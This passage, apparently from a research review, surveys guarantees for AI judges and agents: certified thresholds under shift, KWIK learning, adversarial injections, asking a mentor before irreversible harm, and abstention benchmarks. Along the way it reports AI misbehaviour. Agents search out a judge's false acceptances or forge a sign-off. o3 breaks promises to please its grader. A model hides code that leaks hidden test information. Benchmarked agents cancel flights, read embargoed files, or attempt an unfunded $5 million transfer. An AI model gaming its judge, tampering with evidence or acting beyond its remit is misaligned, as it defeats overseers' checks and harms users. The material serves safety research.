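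In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on language models that choose from a list of options. Designers can't calibrate on a shift nobody has seen, so the researchers fitted the risk score partly on two practice shifts and then tested it on nine others, with three training runs each. At a 10% error target, their full system exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, answering 33% of the shifted inputs, and in 6 of 27 with a 4-billion-parameter model, answering 60%. When they used the model's highest option probability as the score, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 tests and the larger in 5. At a 5% target, the full system never exceeded the limit, but it answered at most 1.4% of shifted inputs.

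Some shifts left no usable threshold. The small model chose correctly on 73% of familiar inputs but on only 18% of banking questions with 77 possible categories. Even among the 5% of those answers it was most confident in, at least 30% were wrong. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the full system still answered about 60% of the time with either model.

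The safest rule in this study calibrated one threshold on familiar data and another on the practice shifts, then applied the stricter one to every input. This reduced failures at the 10% target to 3 and 2 of 27 tests, and lowered the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues found the rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

### Reweighting, and the cost of a coverage floor

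A designer who knows how the mix has changed can still use the old labels. Weighted conformal methods weight each calibration case by its kind's new share of cases divided by its old share. After the merger, each shared folder gets a weight of 50/5 = 10 and each ordinary folder a weight of 50/95, or about 0.53. The weighted error rate on the old labels is then 5.5%, which is correct for the new mix and requires no new labels.

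The weighted estimate is less precise, though. Only 50 of the 1,000 calibration folders were shared, and each error among them counts ten times, so one more such error raises the estimated risk by one percentage point. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 190 ordinary ones. Weighting also can't help with a kind of folder that the calibration set doesn't contain.

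A certified threshold can also meet its risk target by making the agent abstain on almost every case, which is useless to an operator who can staff only a limited number of reviews. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also require a coverage floor, a minimum share of cases that the agent must decide. Their procedure either certifies that both the risk target and the floor hold on the new cases or refuses to give a certificate.

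Requiring a minimum coverage makes the problem harder because the judge can no longer issue only its safest verdicts. After the merger, it could decide all the ordinary folders and still meet a 1% error target. If its confidence doesn't separate good from bad verdicts on shared folders, it can decide only enough of those to bring total coverage to about 53%. In that case, an operator who requires 80% coverage should get a refusal, however much data there is.

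Below that maximum, the cost depends on how close the floor is to it. Let β be the floor and s the gap between the floor and the highest coverage that meets the risk target. Let κ be the amount by which the error probability of the last cases the judge can afford to decide exceeds the target. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues show that certification takes about

$$n\approx\frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled old cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\approx\frac{\beta}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled new cases}.$$

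The designer can measure coverage by running the judge on the unlabelled cases and counting its verdicts, but measuring risk requires labels. Suppose the target risk is 10%, the highest possible coverage is 70%, and the last cases the judge can decide without exceeding the target risk have a 20% chance of error. A coverage floor of 60% then requires on the order of 6,000 labelled and 60 unlabelled cases. Raising the floor to 65% increases these to about 26,000 and 260.

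The formula assumes that the designer knows the weights. Estimating them has a further drawback, and Liu and colleagues show how large it can be. They tested each method in 1,024 synthetic settings and counted the settings in which it issued certificates and those in which it broke the risk target or the floor significantly more often than allowed.

| Method | Settings with certificates | Settings with too many false certificates |
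|---|---:|---:|
| Both promises, known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Both promises, estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal | 40 | 40 |
| Risk only, no coverage floor | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates with no safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |

The last three methods don't jointly guarantee error and coverage under shift, so their failures don't contradict their theorems. But an operator who took their output as a guarantee of both would often be wrong.

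The version with estimated weights assumes that the designer has divided the cases into groups in advance and that all cases within a group have become more or less common by the same factor. In one setting with about a million cases, it issued a certificate every time with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with sixteen. The folder example is favourable because it needs only two groups, as long as the merger didn't also change which shared folders reach the agent. If the designer knows only a limit on how much more common any case has become, some achievable targets can't be certified, however much data is available.

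Liu and colleagues then calibrated on SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia articles, and tried to certify answers to NewsQA, which contains questions about news stories. They required an error rate of at most 10% and coverage of at least 60%. The procedure did not certify the answers in any of the 1,000 repetitions for either language model. Labels that the researchers examined afterwards suggested that this was correct, because the highest coverage at a 10% error rate was about 5% for Llama-3-8B and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, below the required 60%. For Llama-3-8B, the method with no safety margin reported meeting the requirements in 99.9% of repetitions, although its true error rate was about 28%.

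A refusal alone is weak evidence that a target cannot be met. In the synthetic tests, the procedure also refused in nearly all settings where a designer who knew the weights could have obtained a certificate.

### Checking a judge after the cases change

The easiest way to notice a shift is to count the kinds of cases, which requires no labels. Among 50 new folders after the merger, about 25 would be shared, when the designer would expect two or three. Reviewing verdicts is slower. Someone who checks 50 random verdicts and raises an alarm at three or more errors would raise it only about half the time at an error rate of 5.5%. With a disagreement judge, the shift also shows up in the abstention rate, which jumps from 5% to 50%.

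Counting works only for properties that somebody records. A more general test compares how often the judge gives each verdict now with how often it did during calibration. In Saeed and colleagues' simulations, this test detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each answer was the correct one. Tests based on confidence or on the input text missed these changes. But the changes didn't reduce the models' accuracy, so an alarm is a reason to collect labels and doesn't by itself show that the judge has become worse. If the user has changed her mind about what "finished" means, the folders may look exactly as before, and only new verdicts from her can reveal the change.

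The new labels should come from a random sample of current cases, including those the judge decided. The user's answers on deferred folders can't replace this sample, because they cover only the cases on which the judge abstained. The number of labels the designer needs depends mostly on the gap between the judge's true risk and the target. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate that a judge with a true selective risk of 5% needs 179 accepted cases for an 80% chance of certifying a 10% target. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true risk is 9%.

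A designer with too few labels can merge groups and certify them together. Priye and colleagues found that merging well-chosen groups can raise certified coverage, though noisy error estimates removed most of the gain unless the researchers used separate data to build and to compare the candidate groupings. But if ordinary and shared folders are merged under one threshold, a change in their proportions can break the guarantee again.

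With the new sample, the designer should recompute the base risk before looking for a new threshold. The base risk after the merger is 5.5%, so a 1% target requires abstaining on at least 4.5% of folders. The archiving judge would have to abstain on about 47%, because almost nine in ten of its verdicts on shared folders are right and its confidence scores don't separate these from the wrong ones. More calibration data wouldn't change that figure, so the designer would have to improve the judge on shared folders, starting by asking the user whether one team or both must have finished.

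## When outcomes are chosen by the agent or by an adversary

The merger changed which folders reached the judge, but nobody picked the new folders for their effect on its verdicts. An agent that keeps working until its judge accepts the result does select outcomes by their effect on the verdict, whether or not it is trying to. It stops when it reaches a good outcome that the judge accepts or a bad one that the judge wrongly accepts.

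### How a search finds the judge's errors

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad outcomes, and an agent makes 500 independent attempts at a task, all of them bad. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{500}=1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%.$$

An agent that retries until a judge accepts can get many tasks wrong even if the judge's certified error rate is correct. Suppose 1% of the agent's attempts are good, and the judge accepts all of the good attempts and 1% of the bad ones. Only about 1% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but about half of the finished tasks are wrong, because good attempts and wrongly accepted ones are about equally common. If half of the attempts were good, only about 1% of the finished tasks would be wrong. The judge's acceptances are therefore much less reliable on hard tasks, which are the ones an agent retries most.

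A designer can limit the number of attempts. With five attempts, an agent that always fails gets a bad outcome past this judge less than 5% of the time. To allow 500 attempts and keep the chance of any false acceptance across all of them at 1%, the designer would need a judge that wrongly accepts about 0.002% of bad outcomes. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence would require testing the judge on about 149,000 bad outcomes and having it reject all of them.

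Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that repeats one mistake 500 times may be rejected 500 times, while one that reads the judge's reasons and changes whatever the judge objected to may get a bad outcome accepted in far fewer than 100 attempts. Abstention helps when the judge is unsure about the bad outcomes the agent finds, provided those cases go to a person. If the agent instead treats an abstention as a rejection and tries again, it will stop only when the judge confidently accepts an outcome, rightly or wrongly.

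Taylor and colleagues describe a case where a better confidence score wouldn't help. A system has to put food in a room. Its trainers place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label which ones are food. Suppose the system can make an object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich from the angles of both the camera and a person in the room. Both "there is food in the room" and "the sensors give food-like readings" fit every label.

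If the judge receives only the readings, it can't distinguish the fake sandwich from the real one, so it can avoid accepting the fake only by refusing to accept real sandwiches too. The error-free judge's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires that the correct verdict depend only on what the judge can see. Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding more sensors would solve this problem for a highly capable system, and would rather have the system learn a goal about the room itself. On the shared drive, the equivalent of the fake sandwich is a client sign-off that the agent wrote and saved in the folder.

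People outside the system can also adapt to it. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones once they learn the classifier is in use, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters.

### Training that favours the grader

An agent's search can exploit a judge even if the agent has no representation of the judge. Training can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training.

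A model serving its users and a model serving its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers made the two goals conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

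The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke the promise at a rate close to 87%.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single versus double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average during the run, though unevenly. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

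These experiments used coding tasks and beliefs about a training grader, so they don't show how an agent treats a judge in ordinary use. But an agent trained on its judge's verdicts is in much the same position as o3 was with its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. An agent that extracts information about its judge in this way can search for the judge's errors instead of finding them by chance.

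### KWIK learning allows any order of cases

A threshold certified on random cases gives no protection against this kind of selection. Rejectron can handle chosen cases, but it needs the whole batch before it decides any of them. KWIK learning takes cases one at a time, in any order. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define it as follows:

1. The learner receives a class of interpretations, and an adversary picks one of them as correct without telling the learner which.
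2. The adversary presents any case it likes.
3. The learner gives a verdict or answers "I don't know".
4. If a verdict is wrong, the whole run counts as a failure. After "I don't know", the learner finds out the correct verdict.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat indefinitely. The learner must keep the chance of a failed run below δ and the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit. It needs feedback only on the cases it doesn't decide, the same feedback a judge gets when it defers.

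If the class of interpretations is finite, with N members, and the user's answers are noise-free, the error-free judge can do this by asking the user whenever it would otherwise abstain. Each answer rules out at least one interpretation, so the judge asks at most N − 1 questions.

Suppose the judge starts with four readings of "finished", and the user means the last one. The table shows the verdict under each surviving reading.

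| Project | Closed | Signed | Closed and signed | Closed, signed and paid | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, signed, paid | yes | yes | yes | yes | Accepts |
| Closed, unsigned, unpaid | yes | no | no | no | Asks, drops "closed" |
| Open, signed, unpaid | removed | yes | no | no | Asks, drops "signed" |
| Closed, signed, unpaid | removed | removed | yes | no | Asks, drops "closed and signed" |

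After three questions, the judge can decide every later project. If the last project had come first, one answer would have removed three readings. An agent that chose the projects could affect when the judge asks, but it couldn't force a fourth question or a wrong verdict.

Contested cases require more questions, because one answer no longer settles them. Suppose the judge has to report what share of the firm's staff would call an unsigned project finished, and each question gets the opinion of one randomly chosen employee. Li and colleagues' bound for estimating the bias of a coin applies here, so the judge needs at most 185 answers about that one kind of project to be within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

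### When the number of questions explodes

The limit of N − 1 questions is small for four readings but not for a large class. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give the example of singletons, rules under which exactly one case is positive. Suppose the agent records twenty yes-or-no properties of each project, and the user wants to make an exception for one of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Until the judge has seen the exception, any new combination might be it, so an adversary can make the judge ask 1,048,575 questions. A learner that always answered "not the exception" would make one mistake and then know the rule.

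The same thing happens with more natural classes. For rules of the form "archive a project if it has all of these properties", Li and colleagues state that the number of questions can grow like 2^(n/2), where n is the number of properties. Even when the rule is an idle-time cut-off with 365 possible whole-day values, an adversary can choose projects so that each answer removes just one value, forcing 364 questions. When projects arrived at random, the expected number of questions over the first 1,000 projects was about 14.

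KWIK learning also requires realizability, and a condition missing from the hypothesis class, such as the invoice being paid, does more harm when an agent chooses the cases. Projects with unpaid invoices may be rare in a random sample. But archiving a project without following up on its invoice takes less work, so an agent looking for the easiest acceptable result may produce such cases regularly.

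In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) drop the assumption that some interpretation is exactly right and allow the best one to be slightly wrong. They find that learning can then become substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. A judge with fifty features could then need more labels than any user will provide.

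### Accepting a few mistakes to ask less

Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing the learner a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of questions. With k mistakes allowed and N interpretations, the learner needs at most

$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}$$

questions. For 10,000 interpretations, this gives the following limits. The last row comes from always following the majority, which at least halves the version space with every mistake.

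| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 13 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many surviving interpretations support each verdict. If at least 100 support the less popular verdict, it asks. Either answer removes at least 100 interpretations, so the learner asks for this reason at most 100 times. If fewer than 100 do, it gives the majority verdict. If that verdict is wrong, fewer than 100 interpretations remain, and the learner can finish with fewer than 100 further questions and no more mistakes.

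This requires someone to tell the learner when a verdict was wrong. The bound also doesn't limit how bad the mistake is. An agent that searches for accepted outcomes may well find the one false acceptance that the scheme allows, which could involve deleting a folder.

For some classes, the learner can make all its mistakes in the harmless direction. Suppose the designer lists fifty possible defects of an outcome, such as an open task, a missing signature or closure on a Sunday, and the user rejects any outcome with a defect that matters to her. The judge doesn't know which ones do. An algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues would work like this:

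1. If the outcome has a defect that is known to matter, reject it.
2. If all its defects are known to be harmless, accept it.
3. If exactly one of its defects is unresolved and the rest are harmless, ask the user.
4. If two or more are unresolved, reject it without asking.

The judge can be wrong only in step 4, by rejecting a good outcome. When it learns of such an error, it can mark at least two defects as harmless. The number of questions plus twice the number of mistakes is therefore at most fifty, whatever order the outcomes arrive in. If the list includes every defect that matters, the judge never accepts a bad outcome, so an agent cannot find one that it will accept. If the judge rejects an agent's good work, the agent can appeal to the user, and the appeal supplies the feedback the algorithm needs.

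Linear rules are harder. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) reviews Sayedi and colleagues' method for them, which assumes that every case lies at least a certain distance, called the margin, from the boundary between the two verdicts. With ten features and a margin of 0.1, the bound is about 1,100 questions if ten mistakes are allowed and over 10¹⁶ if only one is, leaving out constants. The margin assumption also rules out borderline cases, which are the ones an adversary would choose.

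### Injected cases in a random stream

Most agents meet a mixture of ordinary requests and outcomes that result from a search or an attack. In 2023, Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced a model of such a mixture. At each step, an adversary either lets through a random case from a fixed distribution or injects a case of its own. It can inject as many as it likes, but it can't change the correct verdicts, and the learner never finds out which cases were injected. The learner is penalized for mistakes on every case, but for abstentions only on the ordinary ones.

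If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, it can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that over T cases, for a class of VC dimension d and any β > 0 that the designer chooses,

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected abstentions on ordinary cases}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

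For the idle-time cut-off and a million cases, setting β to a million allows at most 48 mistakes and an average of two abstentions on ordinary projects.

The learner measures the uncertainty left in the version space V by

$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V),$$

where ρ_k(V) is the probability that the surviving interpretations can label k random ordinary cases in every possible way. In particular, ρ₁ is the share of ordinary cases in the disagreement region. For each new case, the learner calculates how much uncertainty would remain after either verdict. If both amounts are large, it abstains, and otherwise it gives the verdict that would leave more. A mistake then leaves the smaller amount, which cuts the total by at least a quarter. The total starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is limited.

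A designer rarely knows the distribution of ordinary cases. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee that holds for every class of finite VC dimension without that knowledge. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their learner makes T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary cases, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1/3. Blanchard and colleagues reduced these to T^α and dT^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. For the cut-off and a million cases, balancing mistakes against abstentions gives about 32,000 of each with the older method and about 1,000 with the newer one.

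No method can do much better. Yu and Blanchard prove that, even for a class of VC dimension 1, some adversary forces every learner to make at least T^α/32 mistakes or abstain on at least T^(1−α)/2 ordinary cases, in expectation. With α = 0, a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 must abstain on at least T/2 ordinary cases in expectation.

These general guarantees cover only an oblivious adversary, which chooses all its injected cases before the judge goes into use. An agent that reads the judge's verdicts and adjusts its next attempt is an adaptive adversary. The result for a known distribution still holds against it. For an unknown distribution, Yu and Blanchard left open whether similar guarantees are possible for every class of finite VC dimension, and Blanchard and colleagues' sharper bounds need extra structure. Linear rules have that structure, but with p features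 and T cases, their bound includes a term that grows like p⁵(log T)⁵. With two features and a million cases, that term is about 16 million, which exceeds the number of cases, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A designer could make the agent closer to oblivious by hiding the judge's verdicts from it until the task is over. This doesn't help if the agent can run its own copy of the judge.

Two features of the model fit a deferring judge poorly. First, the learner finds out the correct verdict either after every case or, in another version, only after the cases it decides, whereas a deferring judge finds out only after the cases it defers. Second, the model does not penalize abstentions on injected cases. If an agent submits nine odd outcomes for every ordinary one, a learner with a perfect score could still send 90% of all cases to a person. The theory for noisy labels has also barely begun,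 since Heinzler analyses such labels only for cut-offs.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

A limit of 48 mistakes offers little protection if the agent can delete folders permanently. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and whose every action carries some chance of irreparable harm. The aim is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding harm to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

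They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 sections, the right action in each section gives no information about the others, and the agent acts a million times in random situations. If it asks the mentor only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. If a wrong action carries an average 0.0025% chance of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, even though the mentor's actions are never dangerous.

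The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy, meaning the rule that gives the mentor's action in each situation, belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are recoverable. Both results also assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation s, and m(s) for the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations s and s′,

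$$|\mu(s,m(s))-\mu(s,m(s'))|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert,$$

where L is a constant. In other words, an action the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the one the mentor would take now.

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action. If the mentor has already taken that action in a situation close enough to the current one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. The agent never needs to observe how close it came to disaster.

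In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment that never resets and where each action affects the next situation. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. Without a mentor, no such guarantee is possible, because one untried action might lead to permanent success and another to permanent failure, and the agent can't tell which is which.

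Their bound on the number of questions an agent asks to avoid catastrophe grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and other factors, an agent taking a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions (3% of steps) with one feature and about 530,000 (53%) with ten. Halving the ten-feature share would take about four million times as many steps.

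The guarantee is weaker for an agent that steers towards unusual situations. For classes of finite VC dimension, it assumes that no kind of situation occurs more than 1/σ times as often as it does in some fixed reference distribution, and the bounds grow with 1/σ. If fake sandwiches make up one in a million outcomes in the reference distribution but the agent always makes one, 1/σ is at least a million. The guarantee holds without this assumption only for a narrower range of classes, which excludes even the class of cut-offs on a continuous scale.

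The mentor doesn't have to explain anything or know the probability of harm, but must be able to act safely in whatever situation the agent has reached. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be reckless too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications in which no mentor is almost always safe. Local generalization also depends on how the agent describes situations. If it describes them only by sensor readings, a fake sandwich is at distance zero from a real one, and the agent won't ask the mentor.

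Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead assumes that the agent can hand a step to an advisor, who then acts in its place, and that the environment is one of finitely many candidates, each with finitely many states. Some states are traps that cause a permanent loss. According to Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper, the agent can eventually do better than its advisor. The advisor must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one, but doesn't need to know which action is best. However, the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states, and a shared drive has an enormous number of possible states.

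Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also combines a mentor with Bayesian inference about the environment. Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the true environment or something close to it, and that the calculations are tractable only in limited settings. They add that reward guarantees in this line of work compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state. An agent that had already deleted everything could meet such a guarantee, so preventing deletion requires a separate safety result.

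### Which guarantees survive a searching agent

A certified threshold can remain valid if the designer counts errors among the outcomes the search produces. The designer fixes the agent, the judge, the threshold and the maximum number of attempts, runs them together on a random sample of tasks, and asks people to check the outcomes the judge accepts. As before, 149 error-free acceptances certify a 2% target at 95% confidence. The same labels can't be used to certify a different threshold, because the agent would then stop at different outcomes. Training the agent further against the judge would also invalidate the labels.

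KWIK learning doesn't need this sample. With twenty possible readings of an instruction, the judge asks the user at most nineteen questions and gives no wrong verdicts, however the agent chooses its outcomes. This is probably the best trade-off available for goal judgments, but it depends on one of the twenty readings being right. If there are too many readings for this approach, the judge can reject whenever it is unsure. False rejections don't help an agent searching for an easy acceptance, but they give the user more appeals to handle.

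Neither method can detect a sign-off that the agent forged if the judge can't tell it from a real one. Asking the user more questions doesn't help if she looks at the same folder. The judge, or the person it defers to, needs evidence that the agent can't alter, such as a confirmation that the client sends directly to the account manager.

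## Stopping and handing over in the middle of a task

A user asks her agent to cancel an outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no window seat and reports that the rebooking failed. It correctly judges that it hasn't met the goal, but the user no longer has a flight. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports leading models behaving this way.

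If getting the window seat has a value of 1 to the user and losing her flight has a value of −10, cancelling before searching makes sense only when the chance of finding a seat is above 10/11, or about 91%. Searching first has almost no downside and removes the risk. The agent therefore has to judge before cancelling whether the rest of the task can succeed, and a threshold certified on finished outcomes doesn't cover that judgment.

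### Testing whether agents stop in time

AgentAbstain contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools, called the trigger, which makes acting wrong. For example, the user may forbid a cancellation unless a traveller check succeeds, and the checking tool works in one task but returns an error in the other. The agent can spot the trigger from the instruction or the list of tools in 166 pairs, but only after it starts using the tools in the other 97.

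A program searches the record of tool calls for critical actions, which are the changes the task requires, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A language model then checks whether the agent declined or asked for clarification in its final message. To pass a task on which it should abstain, the agent must take no critical action and tell the user that it is not going ahead. About half of the pairs require only a report, so those are graded on the final message alone.

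An agent solves a pair only if it passes both tasks. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. Three annotators each judged 94 to 98 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models available by early May 2026, which predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the models in the robot experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were statistically tied for first, solving 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. Gemini passed more of the tasks that called for action than Opus did (90.5% against 76.5%) but fewer of those that called for abstention (65.4% against 79.0%).

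Across all the models, 59.9% of the attempts that called for abstention succeeded. In 19.7%, the agent acted without declining. In 17.8%, it took no critical action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 attempts, it acted first and then declined. A judge that read only the final messages would have counted those 115 as correct abstentions. Acting before declining was most common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which did so in 10.1% and 8.6% of the attempts where the task asked for a change.

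In one of these tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, even though the contradiction had been in the user's request from the start. When a trigger appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures still came after the agent had received it in a tool result. GPT-5.4 opened a file marked confidential and embargoed, acknowledged the label, and analyzed the contents anyway. Agents therefore often need something that prevents the next action as well as a way to detect the problem.

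Three models tried to transfer $5 million from an account holding $4,825 when a task asked them to, and only the lack of funds stopped them. Few people would defend that, but some of the other failures are open to dispute. One task asks the agent to delete every file in a folder, and a user may mean exactly what she wrote. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules describe a reasonable default agent and that an organisation's own policies could set different limits.

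### Does restraint come with skill?

Within each model, passing one task of a pair was almost unrelated to passing the other (the average correlation was −0.10). Liu and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone won't make agents abstain when they should.

They also calculated how well each model separates the two kinds of task, regardless of its overall tendency to act, and these figures leave some room for doubt. The measure rose from 1.49 for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5. It hardly changed between two generations of DeepSeek, where the newer model mainly had a stronger tendency to act. So newer models in some families were better at telling when to stop, even though skill at one task of a pair didn't predict skill at the other.

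A prompt can change a model's readiness to act. The researchers told three models to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if a check failed. Gemini 3 Flash then solved 62.9% of pairs, up from 40.1% and above the best score in the main test. Opus 4.7 fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it now declined 41% of the tasks it should have carried out. The researchers wrote this prompt knowing the benchmark's categories, so a designer shouldn't expect the same gain elsewhere.

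*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) is another benchmark from about the same time. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some become impossible, for instance because the item to buy is missing, and measures how quickly agents stop. In AgentAbstain, agents that stopped correctly made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls after the trigger appeared, depending on the model. Two extra calls are harmless if both are searches, but could do harm if one is a cancellation.

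### Stopping where rival policies would act differently

None of these agents has a guarantee that it will stop in time. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang prove such a guarantee for an agent that imitates an expert. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron from single cases to whole runs.

The learner has complete recordings of the expert's runs in a familiar environment. From a new environment, it has recordings that show the situations the expert met but not the actions the expert took, much as dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering. When every policy always takes the same action in the same situation, the algorithm works as follows:

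1. It keeps every policy in its class that matches the expert's action at every step of the complete recordings.
2. It picks one of these, the base policy, to carry out the task.
3. For each rival that also survived, it finds the point in each recording from the new environment where the rival would first act differently from the base policy.
4. It chooses a small set of rivals, called validators. For any surviving policy, at least one validator must nearly always disagree with the base policy as early as that policy does.
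5. In use, the agent follows the base policy and stops before the first action on which any validator disagrees.

Suppose the expert searched for a new seat before every cancellation, and every search in the complete recordings found one. Both "cancel once the search is finished" and "cancel once the search has found a seat" fit these recordings. The two policies call for different actions when a search finds nothing, so an agent that follows one and uses the other as a validator stops before cancelling the user's old flight.

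As with Rejectron, the protection depends on realizability, which means that the expert's policy is in the class. If it is, the agent will nearly always stop before doing something the expert wouldn't have done.

An agent built on a language model chooses its actions partly at random, so two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron then adds up the differences. If the base policy takes action a with probability p(a) and a validator takes it with probability q(a), the difference at that step is the squared Hellinger distance,

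$$d^2 = 1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}.$$

At each step, the agent measures the distance between the base policy and each validator, which is 0 if the two policies match and 1 if they have no action in common. It keeps a running total of these distances for each validator and stops when any total exceeds a budget θ. For example, if the base policy gives two actions probabilities of 50% and 50%, and a validator gives them 60% and 40%, each step adds about 0.005, so the total exceeds a budget of 0.1 at the twentieth step.

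### Two guarantees that don't depend on the number of steps

SeqRejectron limits how often the agent stops in the familiar environment and how much worse than the expert it does before stopping in the new one. Let N be the number of policies in the class, m the number of complete recordings, n the number from the new environment, and η a tolerance that the designer chooses. For policies without randomness, leaving out a small computational error, the following bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

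$$\Pr(\text{stops in familiar environment})\le\frac{Z}{m},$$

$$\Pr(\text{departs from expert before stopping in new environment})\le\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n},$$

$$\text{where}\quad Z=\left(\left\lceil\log_2\tfrac{5}{\delta}\right\rceil\left\lceil\tfrac{2}{\eta}\right\rceil+1\right)\ln N+\ln\tfrac{5}{\delta}.$$

The agent's expected extra cost before stopping is at most the probability that it departs from the expert times the largest possible cost of a run. With 1,000 policies, δ = 5%, η = 10% and 100,000 recordings of each kind, the agent stops in at most about 1% of familiar runs and departs from the expert before stopping in at most about 17% of new runs. With 10,000 recordings of each kind, these limits rise to about 10% and 53%.

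These formulas don't include the length of a run. If a designer applied Rejectron separately at each of H steps, the error allowed at each step would have to be H times smaller. The number of recordings needed grows with the inverse square of that error, so a task with 50 steps would need roughly 2,500 times as many as a task with one step.

SeqRejectron avoids this by counting only the agent's first departure from the expert in each run. Until then, the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has met the same situations. Later steps don't affect the count, because the agent has either stopped by then or already counts as having failed.

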